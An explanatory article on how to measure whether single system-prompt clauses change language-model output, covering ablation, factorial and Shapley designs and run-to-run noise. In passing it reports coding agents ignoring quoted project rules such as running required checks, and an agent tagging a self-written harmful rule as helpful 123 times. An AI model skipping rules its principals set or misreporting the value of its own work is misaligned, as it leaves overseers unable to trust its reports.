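# Which system prompt clauses actually change model behavior

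## What is a system prompt, and what counts as a clause changing behavior?

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's first message. It usually gives the model a name or role and sets rules for format, tone, forbidden topics and the use of tools such as web search. Some system prompts are a single sentence, while others are very long. aiworld.eu's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) put the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, or up to 70 pages, and found that growing length was the strongest trend across providers. The count is approximate because it relies on prompts that outsiders extracted from the products. Anthropic publishes a core prompt for Claude, but when the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, the reply described further,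 unpublished blocks on tools, memory and web search that follow the core prompt.

We can tell what a sentence in a system prompt asks for by reading it, but we need evidence to tell whether it changes the model's output. To answer that question, we first need to define some terms.

### How the text reaches the model

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant and sometimes tool. Before the model receives them, software called a chat template joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and produces. The template also adds special tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it has. The model then continues the sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source library, gives the example of a system message that tells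 a model to talk like a pirate, followed by a user's question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts both messages in one string, and the model continues it with an answer in the style of a pirate.

Templates differ between models, even two trained from the same base, and using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. OpenAI warns that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the company's message format.

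Some templates also add text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of two open models in its evaluation appendix. The LLaDA-8B template only wraps the user's message, while the Dream-7B template also inserts a system message, "You are a helpful assistant." An experimenter who deletes the system prompt from Dream-7B therefore replaces it with this message, so a "no system prompt" condition can mean different things for two models in the same study.

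Any priority a model gives system text over user text is learned in training. The template marks the message as system text, but it does not check the model's output against the rules or block words that break them. Products often add monitoring and other safeguards around the model, but those are separate layers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's public document about intended model behavior, describes the document's ranking of instruction sources as a training target and acknowledges that production models do not yet fully match the document.

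*I tested if system prompts actually matter, here's what I found* (2026), a small informal test, put a demand for uppercase in a user message, followed by a request for a lowercase greeting in a system message. GPT-5.4 answered in lowercase, but swapping the two roles made it answer in capitals. The swap made no difference on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A few calls prove little about either model, but larger studies have found similar results. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found across 14 open-weight models that the system role is one cue alongside position and labelling, and does not guarantee priority.

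### What a clause is

Here is an invented system prompt for a library's help desk:

> You are Mara, the assistant of Northgate Library.
> Answer in at most three sentences.
> Be warm, but do not flatter the reader.
> Never reveal what another member has borrowed.
> Before you say whether a book is available, look it up with the catalogue tool.

A clause is one separable instruction or statement in a prompt, usually a sentence or a bullet. The library's prompt has an identity line, a format rule, a manner rule, a safety rule and a tool rule. But it arguably has six clauses, because the manner rule contains two instructions, and an editor could delete the ban on flattery while keeping the warmth. Researchers choose how finely to divide a prompt, and their choice affects what they can learn from a test. If they remove the whole manner rule, they can't tell which of its two instructions mattered.

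Three other terms overlap with "system prompt". A persona is text that tells the model who it is, such as the line about Mara; it often opens a system prompt but can also appear in a user's message. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a file of standing instructions in a software project, which a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code) loads when it starts work there. A constitution is a written statement of principles that a developer uses to train a model or places in its prompt. If a developer uses it only in training, it can shape behavior without appearing in the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec is roughly this kind of document, although OpenAI says its primary audience is human.

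### Effect and compliance

The clause effect is the difference in how often a behavior occurs with the clause and without it, all else held fixed:

**effect = P(behavior | prompt with the clause) − P(behavior | prompt without the clause)**

The formula uses probabilities because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. Each probability is an average over a stated set of inputs, such as 500 questions from library members, and researchers estimate it by running the model and counting how often the behavior occurs. A grader must be able to mark the behavior as present or absent, but the clause doesn't have to mention it. The effect can also be negative. For example, the three-sentence limit might reduce how often Mara adds a caveat.

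The compliance rate, unlike the effect, is how often the output satisfies the clause, whether or not the clause caused it. Suppose a prompt contains "answer in English" and the model answers English questions in English 99% of the time. If it would do so 98% of the time without the clause, the effect is one percentage point. The 98% is the model's default behavior, meaning what it does on the same input when the clause is absent. If users write in Spanish instead, the default might fall to 3% and compliance to 95%, giving the same clause an effect of 92 points.

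A real case of this gap comes from Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, who gave four coding agents bugs to fix in open-source projects that have rules about AI contributions. In one condition the agents worked in the untouched project. In another, the researchers copied the relevant rule word for word into the instruction file that the agent loads automatically. The projects already contained these rules somewhere, so the first condition is not quite "without the clause". It comes close, however, since the agents opened the file with the rule in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. Some of the results:

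| Rule | Agent's model | Untouched project | Rule quoted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Run the required checks | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| Disclose the use of AI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% | +40 |
| Disclose the use of AI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 20% | −3 |
| Do not contribute AI work | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 10% | +10 |
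| Do not contribute AI work | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.5's 92% compliance is weak evidence that quoting a rule works, because that model runs the checks even when the rule isn't quoted. The disclosure rule has lower compliance but a far larger effect, between 36 and 43 points on three of the four agents. Each cell has only 25 to 30 runs, so the differences of three or four points are indistinguishable from zero, and even the ten-point rise is three runs out of 30.

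Experimenters can narrow the gap between the two quantities by choosing a rule that the model would not follow by default. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) pairs each input with two instructions, one asking small language models to do a task normally and one asking for a clearly defined alternative. A model can answer the normal instruction correctly without following it, because the correct answer may also be its default, but a model that gives the usual answer to the alternative instruction has used its default instead of following the instruction.

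### Four reasons for finding no effect

A removal test can show no difference for at least four reasons, so the result alone doesn't establish that the clause is useless. These reasons call for different responses from whoever maintains the prompt.

The model may already do what a clause requires, as GPT-5.5 does with the required checks. Training can make a clause redundant over time. An early version of the Model Spec advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but according to OpenAI, current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Deleting such a clause is harmless on a model that already behaves this way, but can matter if someone later uses the prompt with a model that doesn't.

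Another clause may produce the same behavior. Suppose the library's prompt also said "Keep it short, since most members read on a phone", and that replies stay within three sentences 30% of the time with neither clause, 90% with either one and 91% with both. Removing one clause from the full prompt lowers that share by 1 point, but adding either clause alone raises it by 60. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) formally separates these two effects by comparing how a model's word probabilities shift when one constraint is removed from the full set with how they shift when that constraint is used alone. An editor who tests the two brevity clauses only by removing one at a time will conclude that each is unnecessary, but if the editor then deletes both, only 30% of replies will stay within three sentences.

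Sometimes the test inputs never trigger the clause. Questions about opening hours don't test the rule on borrowing records, so compliance will be 100% with or without it. Rarely triggered clauses have a milder version of the same problem. If 2% of inputs trigger a clause and it raises compliance by 80 percentage points on those, the average effect over all inputs is 1.6 points, which a small experiment will miss. This is especially common with safety rules, since developers often write them for requests that hardly ever arrive.

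Finally, the model may ignore the clause. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chatbot that led people through reflection exercises in two studies. Only one study's prompt told the chatbot to ask one question at a time, yet about 40% of its turns asked several questions in both studies. GPT-5.3-Codex similarly ignored the quoted rule on checks, although it was able to comply. When Yang and colleagues sent a message after the run naming the omission, the agent ran the checks in all 27 cases. An instruction that has no effect in a standing file can therefore work when it is sent later and names a specific failure.

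Compliance rates on inputs that call for the behavior help tell these cases apart. If the behavior is common with and without the clause, the clause is redundant because training or other text already produces the behavior. The clause would work on its own but adds nothing here. If the behavior is rare in both conditions, the model is not following the clause. A clause is inert if it makes no measurable difference in any tested context, but a new model or a new kind of user can reveal an effect that earlier tests could not show.

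### An effect belongs to a model, a prompt and a set of inputs

The claim that a clause works is incomplete unless it names the model, because the same wordings can have different effects on different models. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested one rule in four wordings on 86 programming tasks, with three repetitions each. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of any Python function that the agent added or changed. Nothing else would prompt a model to write that comment, so the compliance rate is very nearly the rule's effect. Compliance ranged from 64.2% to 78.0% across wordings on Claude Opus 5, and from 17.3% to 71.6% on Claude Sonnet 5 in the same coding tool. The best wording for Sonnet did about as well as the middling ones for Opus. A developer who tested only on Opus would have underestimated how much wording can matter.

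This dependence probably explains much of the disagreement in the research literature. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 on what they call system-level instructions, which include system prompts and other text meant to persist or to outrank the user's. They coded each paper's claims about what such instructions can achieve as supportive or critical. On whether the instructions can induce a specific behavior, 148 claims were supportive and 11 critical. The count was 12 to 72 on whether the effects are stable across contexts and over time, 45 to 42 on whether models reliably follow a ranking of instructions, 25 to 32 on whether longer or more specific prompts improve performance, and 39 to 65 on whether an effect found in one setting transfers to another.

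These tallies count statements, so they don't measure the size of any effect, and one paper could contribute several statements. Two annotators divided most of the reading after a shared pilot, so personal judgment could have affected the coding, but the imbalance between the first two counts is too large to be explained by that. Researchers broadly agree that a system prompt can change what a model does, but they mostly doubt that the change will persist in a different setting.

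Governments have started to rely on the text of system prompts. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to federal agencies disclose the system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes it in the specification given to evaluators. Neumann and colleagues found that the US rules do not specify how to test a disclosed prompt's effect on behavior, and that the EU code does not specify how to assess whether such effects are stable.

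## How can the effect of a single clause be measured?

The size of a clause effect can depend on which other clauses are in the prompt, as it did with the library's two brevity clauses. A simpler version of that example helps to compare the ways of measuring it. Clause A is "Keep replies short", clause B is "Most members read on a phone, so be brief", and we count how many replies stay under 50 words:

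| Clauses in the prompt | Short replies |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| A only | 80% |
| B only | 80% |
| A and B | 80% |

Clause A adds 60 percentage points when B is absent and nothing when B is present. Experimental designs differ in which of these comparisons they make, or in how they average them. They also differ greatly in how much testing they require, which is easiest to count in prompt versions (particular combinations of clauses) because each version has to run on the whole set of test inputs.

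### Removing or adding one clause

Leave-one-out testing starts from the full prompt and removes one clause at a time, keeping all the others in place. If v is the rate of the behavior, then for a clause c:

**leave-one-out effect of c = v(all clauses) − v(all clauses except c)**

Leave-one-out requires n + 1 versions of a prompt with n clauses. For ten clauses and 500 test questions, that makes 5,500 model runs. An editor can use the result to judge whether a given line can be cut from the current prompt, but the result only holds for the first deletion. In the example, both clauses get a score of 0.

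The opposite test adds one clause at a time to an empty prompt. It also takes n + 1 versions, but keeps all the other clauses out:

**add-one effect of c = v(c alone) − v(no clauses)**

Adding each clause alone to an empty prompt assigns 60 points to each, or 120 in total, although the two together raise the rate by only 60. The empty prompt also needs checking, because a chat template may fill it with a default system message.

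Testing clauses by adding them one at a time misses those that only work together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tracing an output back to passages in the model's context, gives the example of a model that reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence supports the conclusion alone, so neither gets much credit. The same problem arises in a system prompt when one line defines a "premium member" and another says what to offer premium members.

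Leave-one-out overcounts when two inputs produce a result only in combination. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work through such a case in *llmSHAP*. Removing either input eliminates the whole result, so each gets full credit and the total is twice the real change.

Running both the add-one and leave-one-out tests on a prompt with n clauses takes 2n + 2 versions of the prompt. A clause with a large add-one effect and no leave-one-out effect probably duplicates the effect of another clause, and the opposite pattern suggests that it depends on another clause. Neither test identifies the other clause.

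### Replacing or reversing a clause

Deleting a clause also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. Experimenters can avoid this by replacing the clause with neutral text of the same length. They can also replace it with its opposite, which makes the contrast larger. Each kind of replacement adds one prompt version to test per clause.

Reversing an instruction can show that a model responds to it even when deleting it changes almost nothing. Deleting "answer in English" has almost no effect when users write in English, but changing it to "answer in French" may change nearly every reply. However, this comparison combines the effects of the original clause and its replacement, so it doesn't measure the effect of the original alone.

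*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tried both kinds of replacement on single sentences. The study gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a "behavioral specification", a document of about 7,000 tokens describing how the writer of a historical autobiography reasons. The model then predicted how that person would respond to situations from a part of the book not used for the document. Five model judges scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the person's own words.

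Gulaya tested single sentences in 16 cases where added context had raised the score unusually sharply. In each case, it treated the sentence that shared the most words with the question and the real response as the most likely cause. One version of the document replaced that sentence with neutral biographical text of the same length, and another replaced it with a sentence describing the opposite behavior, written by a second model. The neutral text lowered the score by an average of 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.35 to +0.45), while the opposite sentence raised it by 0.24 points (0.02 to 0.45).

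Gulaya offers two explanations for the null result on removal. The document expresses the same patterns in several places, so the model can still find a pattern after one sentence is removed. Reruns were also noisy. When Gulaya ran the unchanged document again at temperature 0, which should minimize randomness, the average score was 1.44 points below the recorded one, and 9 of the 16 cases moved by more than a point. Changes that large can easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. We should expect the average to fall somewhat on a rerun, because the 16 cases were picked for their large gains.

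The redundancy explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. Confirming it would require simultaneously removing every sentence that expresses a pattern, which Gulaya lists as future work. The word-overlap rule may also have picked the wrong sentences.

Reversing a clause can also show that a model reacts to the clause's topic more than its meaning. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) placed instructions before the sum "3+2=" and measured how probable the answer 5 became on two open-weight models. "To do addition, add the two numbers" raised the probability on both. "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" also raised it, by about three-quarters as much on Mistral-7B and half as much on GPT-OSS-20B. An experimenter who only deleted the correct instruction would have found a positive effect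 and naturally attributed it to the instruction's meaning.

### Running every combination, or a few

A full factorial design runs every combination of clauses, which takes 2ⁿ versions: 4 for two clauses, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Since each clause is present in half of the versions, every run helps to estimate the effect of every clause. The design can also measure interactions, usually through a regression. For two clauses the model is:

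**y = β₀ + β_A x_A + β_B x_B + β_AB x_A x_B + error**

Here y is the rate of the behavior, and x_A is 1 if clause A is present and 0 if it is absent. The last coefficient, β_AB, is the interaction. In the example, β₀ is 20, β_A and β_B are both 60, and β_AB is −60, because the two clauses together raise the rate by 60 points less than the sum of their separate effects.

Leaving out the interaction term changes all the other estimates. The best fit then adds 30 points for each clause, predicting 35% with neither clause, 65% with one and 95% with both. Each prediction is off by 15 points. The model still explains two-thirds of the variation between the four versions, so a fairly good fit doesn't show that clauses act independently.

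Lauziere and colleagues had the same problem in a full factorial experiment on their one sum. Each prompt began with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any combination of ten worked sums, five correct and five wrong, or by none of them. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The score was the probability of answering 5 divided by that probability for the bare sum, so the bare sum scored 1.

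A regression without interactions explained 72% of the variation on Mistral-7B and 76% on GPT-OSS-20B, but it estimated the bare sum at 1.6 and 3.3 instead of 1. Although the overall fit looks good, such a regression would badly mispredict the behavior of a nearly empty prompt.

Adding interactions between up to four worked sums raised the explained share to about 85% and 80%. The researchers also used a procedure that keeps only statistically significant terms. Among the pairs of wrong sums it kept, the interaction was positive in 11 of 14 on Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 on GPT-OSS-20B, meaning that a second wrong sum usually added less damage than it would have caused alone.

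The instructions had very different effects on the two models. "Pretend you're a math expert" raised the score by 0.05 on Mistral-7B and lowered it by 3.06 on GPT-OSS-20B. These numbers come from a single arithmetic problem with a one-token answer, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting the effects of such instructions elsewhere.

A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only some of the combinations, but an interaction between clauses can then look like the effect of another clause. For example, adding an inert clause C to the two-clause example gives eight combinations, and an experiment might test only four: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. The versions with C score 20% and 80%, an average of 50%, and the versions without it both score 80%. C's estimated effect is therefore −30 points, although C does nothing.

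In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) developed designs in which every prompt contains the same small number of components. Their case study screened 15 instructions for solving math word problems, three at a time. They ran 21 of the 455 possible trios, each on the same 200 problems with Llama 3.1 8B. The main experiment took 4,200 model calls, and a pilot took another 800. A full factorial on the same problems would take about 6.6 million.

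The same two instructions came out as harmful in all three variants of the design that were tuned with the pilot's results: one to define variables and set up equations, and one to organize the information in a table or list. Xie and colleagues then tested the rankings from nine designs on new problems, where the model scored about 83% with no added instructions. For eight of the nine, a prompt with the three lowest-ranked instructions scored 4 to 7 points below that baseline. Prompts with the three highest-ranked instructions gained at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

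A randomly drawn design did about as well on the new problems, with a loss of 6.7 points and a gain of 1.1. The case study is therefore weak evidence for the optimized designs, but it shows that 21 prompts can be enough to find a clearly harmful instruction.

The smaller design has two limitations. Fifteen instructions form 105 pairs, and 21 trios contain at most 63 of them. At least 42 pairs therefore never appeared together, so the analysis has to assume that interactions between instructions are small. Also, because every prompt contains exactly three instructions, the main experiment only compares instructions with one another, and if all 15 were equally harmful, the estimated effect of each would be zero.

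### Including clauses at random

An experimenter can toss a coin for each clause on every run to decide whether to include it, instead of choosing the combinations in advance. Other clauses will then be about equally common in the runs with and without a given clause, so the difference in behavior between the two groups estimates that clause's average effect.

ContextCite, a method that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses random removals to explain a single answer. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly removes random parts of the context and records how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a sparse linear model, a regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how much one part of the context supports the answer. The method can explain why an assistant gave a particular reply, but not how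 a clause changes replies in general. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models usually don't reveal.

Wang and colleagues, who developed a competing method called TracLLM, found that ContextCite performed less well on long contexts. They also object to averaging over all combinations, because a passage that matters only alongside certain others gets little credit. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest contributions it measures for each passage, for example the top 20%. This helps find important passages, but it would exaggerate the effects of prompt clauses because random noise also produces some large values.

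*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied random inclusion across many tasks, using agents that write themselves lessons after each task and load the resulting "playbook" into their prompt for later tasks. A single lesson rarely changes success by enough to stand out from the noise of a few hundred runs, so the researchers sorted each playbook's lessons into eight blocks by topic. In each practice run, they included each block with a probability of one half. They then estimated all eight effects from 600 to 684 runs, using a regression with a separate baseline for each task.

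They calculated that leave-one-out testing would need 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision. For m blocks the ratio is (m + 1)/2, so a prompt of 20 clauses would need 10.5 times as many.

Some rules in the experiment sounded useful but did serious harm. One required the agent to pass "a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" whenever it called the function that ends a task. The tasks involved operating everyday apps, and many were supposed to end without an answer. Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks with the block of such rules in its prompt, compared with 37.5% without it, and the block lowered task success by about 32 points.

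The agent had tagged that rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between the agents' tags and the measured effects was only 0.21. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did better, tagging its harmful rules mostly as harmful. The larger model wrote no such rule when it could see which tests it had failed, and not just whether it had passed overall.

Entire playbooks could be harmful too, and one lowered success by 69.6 points. Over 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, the researchers' full procedure reached an average success of 66.9, against 55.5 with whole playbooks, 54.1 with none and 53.8 when the agents themselves chose which lessons to keep. Most of this gain didn't require measuring blocks, since growing three playbooks and using practice tasks to choose the best one, or none, scored 66.4. Measuring blocks helped more when playbooks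 had grown for longer, adding 3.1 points over choosing among whole playbooks.

When a coin toss decides whether each clause is included, this method estimates the Banzhaf value, a clause's average effect over all combinations of the other clauses, weighted equally. In the two-clause example, the Banzhaf value of each clause is 30 points.

The experimenter can also include each clause with a probability p other than one half. The estimated effect of A in the example is then 60 × (1 − p). A very low p approximates the add-one test, and a p close to 1 approximates leave-one-out. The usual choice of one half gives the most precise estimates, but it tests prompts with about half of their clauses missing, and the model may behave differently with those than with the finished prompt. Raising p to 0.9 keeps the tested prompts closer to the finished one but, by Pham and colleagues' variance formula,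 requires about 2.8 times as many runs for the same precision.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. To apply it to clauses, imagine adding them to an empty prompt in every possible order and recording how much each one changes the behavior when it arrives. A clause's Shapley value is its average over all the orders:

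**φ(c) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with c) − v(S)]**

The sum runs over every set S of the other clauses, where s is the number of clauses in S and n is the total number of clauses, including c. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the clauses in S come before c.

The two-clause example has only two orders. Clause A adds 60 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. B's is also 30, and together they add up to 60, the whole effect of the pair. Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, but Banzhaf values don't always. If a prompt had three clauses and any one of them were enough to produce the 60-point effect, each would have a Shapley value of 20 and a Banzhaf value of 15.

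This fair division hides a distinction that matters to an editor. Suppose that neither clause did anything alone, but that the pair raised the rate from 20% to 80%:

| Measure | Either clause is enough | Both clauses are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 60 |
| Add-one effect of each | 60 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 30 | 30 |
| Interaction | −60 | +60 |

The Shapley value is 30 in both cases, although an editor could safely delete one clause in the first case, while deleting one in the second would remove the entire effect. Shapley values can rank clauses by overall contribution, but an editor deciding what to delete also needs the leave-one-out effect or the interaction.

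Computing exact Shapley values requires testing all 2ⁿ versions, as many as a full factorial design. Researchers often sample some of the possible orders instead, but Wang and colleagues report that sampling few orders is inaccurate and sampling many takes a lot of computation.

The guarantee that the values add up also assumes that each combination of clauses has one fixed score. Naudot and colleagues analyzed what happens when the model's output is random. In the example, the calculation uses v(A alone) twice, as the result of adding A first and as the starting point for adding B second. The two uses cancel in the total, but if the experimenter measures this rate separately each time and gets 80% and then 76%, the sum of the Shapley values is off by 2 points. Averaging more samples reduces the discrepancy but may not eliminate it.

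Storing and reusing each combination's score restores the exact total. It also reduces the number of model calls from about n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ if each score takes one call. But a stored score can still be wrong, and Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing it can make the system look less random than it is.

The Shapley method also gives a value of zero to any clause that never changes the measured score. But when output is random, the measured score will rarely be identical with and without a clause in every combination, even if the clause has no effect. A small nonzero Shapley value is therefore not evidence that a clause does anything.

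Naudot and colleagues also tested an approximation that needs fewer prompt versions. It calculates Shapley values within a window of neighboring inputs while keeping all the others in the prompt, then slides the window along. A window of one is the same as leave-one-out, and a window covering everything gives the full Shapley value. For 20 clauses and a window of three, it needs at most 144 versions instead of 1,048,576. But it can only detect redundancy between clauses in the same window, so it would miss the redundancy if a long prompt restated a rule much later.

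### Learning rules from many edits

All of these designs measure the effects of particular sentences, and their results may not generalize well to new ones. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, looked for more general patterns. They worked with user questions, math problems and image captions rather than system prompts. A model proposed edits that each added, removed or replaced one concept, and an automatic grader recorded whether the output met a goal, such as staying under 50 words.

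A language model summarized these results as a list of edits that tend to succeed or fail, then revised the list based on how well it predicted the results of other edits. Kalibhat and colleagues call this list a constitution, although it summarizes experimental findings, not principles for a model to follow. For the word limit, predictions based on the final list were correct 87% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but the first draft was almost as accurate. For edits meant to make GPT-5 fail at math, revising the list raised prediction accuracy from 69% to 76%.

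Using the list to choose new edits, up to four per prompt, also raised GPT-5's success rate on the word limit from 33% to 86%. The average relative increase across all models and tasks was 186%. These rates cover sequences of edits, so they don't give the effect of any single edit. Some patterns were also specific to one model. For example, adding irrelevant variables to a math problem hurt GPT-5's performance but made little difference to o4-mini or the two Gemini 2.5 models.

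## How can a real effect be told apart from noise?

The two scores in an ablation can differ for reasons unrelated to what the clause says. A model's answers vary between runs, and deleting a line also shortens the prompt. It is just as easy to miss a real effect by using a small test or badly chosen inputs. Each of these problems has remedies, but many require more runs.

### Variation between identical runs

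*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The researchers ran coding agents built on three open-weight models through the same 500 software tasks, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Someone who deleted a line from the system prompt between two such runs could easily mistake a three-point drop caused by noise for an effect of the deletion.

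Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks tokens) to 0 didn't stop scores from varying. One agent using Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding and parallel processing on the server can change which token the model picks, and a small early difference can lead an agent to a different solution.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can distort the result. Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and a clause raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 90%. At temperature 0 the model picks the more likely answer, which is "yes" with or without the clause, so the clause appears to do nothing.

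Scores for the same unmodified model can also vary between server instances. They varied by up to about 3 points on the test that Kaplan (2026) developed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to detect changes in a model's tendencies after fine-tuning. It's therefore safer to run both versions of a prompt on the same server in the same session than to compare a new result with an earlier baseline.

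A null test checks whether the error bars are wide enough. The experimenter runs the unchanged prompt twice and analyzes the results as if one run were an ablation. Kaplan compared 40 model configurations with themselves, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two cases, as expected from chance alone.

### How many runs a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For two independent sets of runs, the number needed for each version of the prompt is approximately:

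**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of the behavior with and without the clause. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If deleting a clause lowers the rate from 80% to 77%, the square bracket equals 0.337 and n is about 2,900. Smaller effects quickly become expensive:

| True change | Runs per version |
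|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

With 500 runs per version, a fall from 80% must be at least about 7.5 points for a test to detect it four times out of five. Detecting small changes in coding agents also takes many runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on the 500-task benchmark takes about 9 full runs, and a 1-point gain takes about 36.

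A paired design reduces this cost by giving both versions of the prompt the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out:

**variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂**

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores across questions, and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting the fall from 80% to 77% takes about 1,470 questions instead of 2,900.

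Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in the answers themselves, which pairing doesn't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either technique alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should help at least as much with two prompts that differ by one line, since the same model answers both.

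Ten answers to each of 50 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 500, and an analysis that treats the repeated answers as independent will produce error bars that are too narrow. Groups of related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

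### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

If trivial changes to a prompt, such as a different separator, can shift a score by several points, then a shift of that size after deleting a clause would be weak evidence that the clause's content mattered. Researchers call this problem prompt sensitivity, which is a change in a model's output or score when a prompt is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

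In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitals, colons and spacing. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

Formatting could reverse which of two models looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 examples. A significance test on a single wording accounts for chance variation in the questions and answers, but not for the effect of changing the wording.

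A larger 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing also changed scores and rankings. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. Many studies use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the listed options instead of grading a full answer, or rigid matching, which accepts an answer only in one expected form. Both can mark a model wrong when it would give the right answer in a different form. Sclar and colleagues had used both kinds of grading.

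Hua and colleagues tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared the usual scoring with a model judge given the question, the correct answer and the response. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation across templates was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rule-based grader accepted equivalent expressions, its scores were about as stable as the judge's. Rule-based grading can therefore work well if the rules accept every correct form.

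An average score can stay stable even when many answers change. Human graders checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, some templates produced a correct answer and others a wrong one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, which is not a problem for a benchmark score but may matter to someone who depends on individual replies.

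*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing a prompt changed individual labels that models gave to medical records. With prompts tuned only for accuracy, paraphrasing changed 7% to 9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's labels, depending on the task, and 17% to 45% of GPT-OSS-20B's. These figures come from 50 records per task and three paraphrases, and they may include some ordinary variation between runs.

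In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. They then masked combinations of words in the question and options, and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer, log[p/(1 − p)], for each combination. From these values they calculated the interactions between words, using the same arithmetic as for clauses in a factorial design.

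The sensitivity score is the average relative change in the larger interactions when the template changes. It can range from 0 to 2, and the 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even when a model gave the same answer with both templates, 60% to 80% of these interactions typically reversed sign, more than doubled, or fell by more than half.

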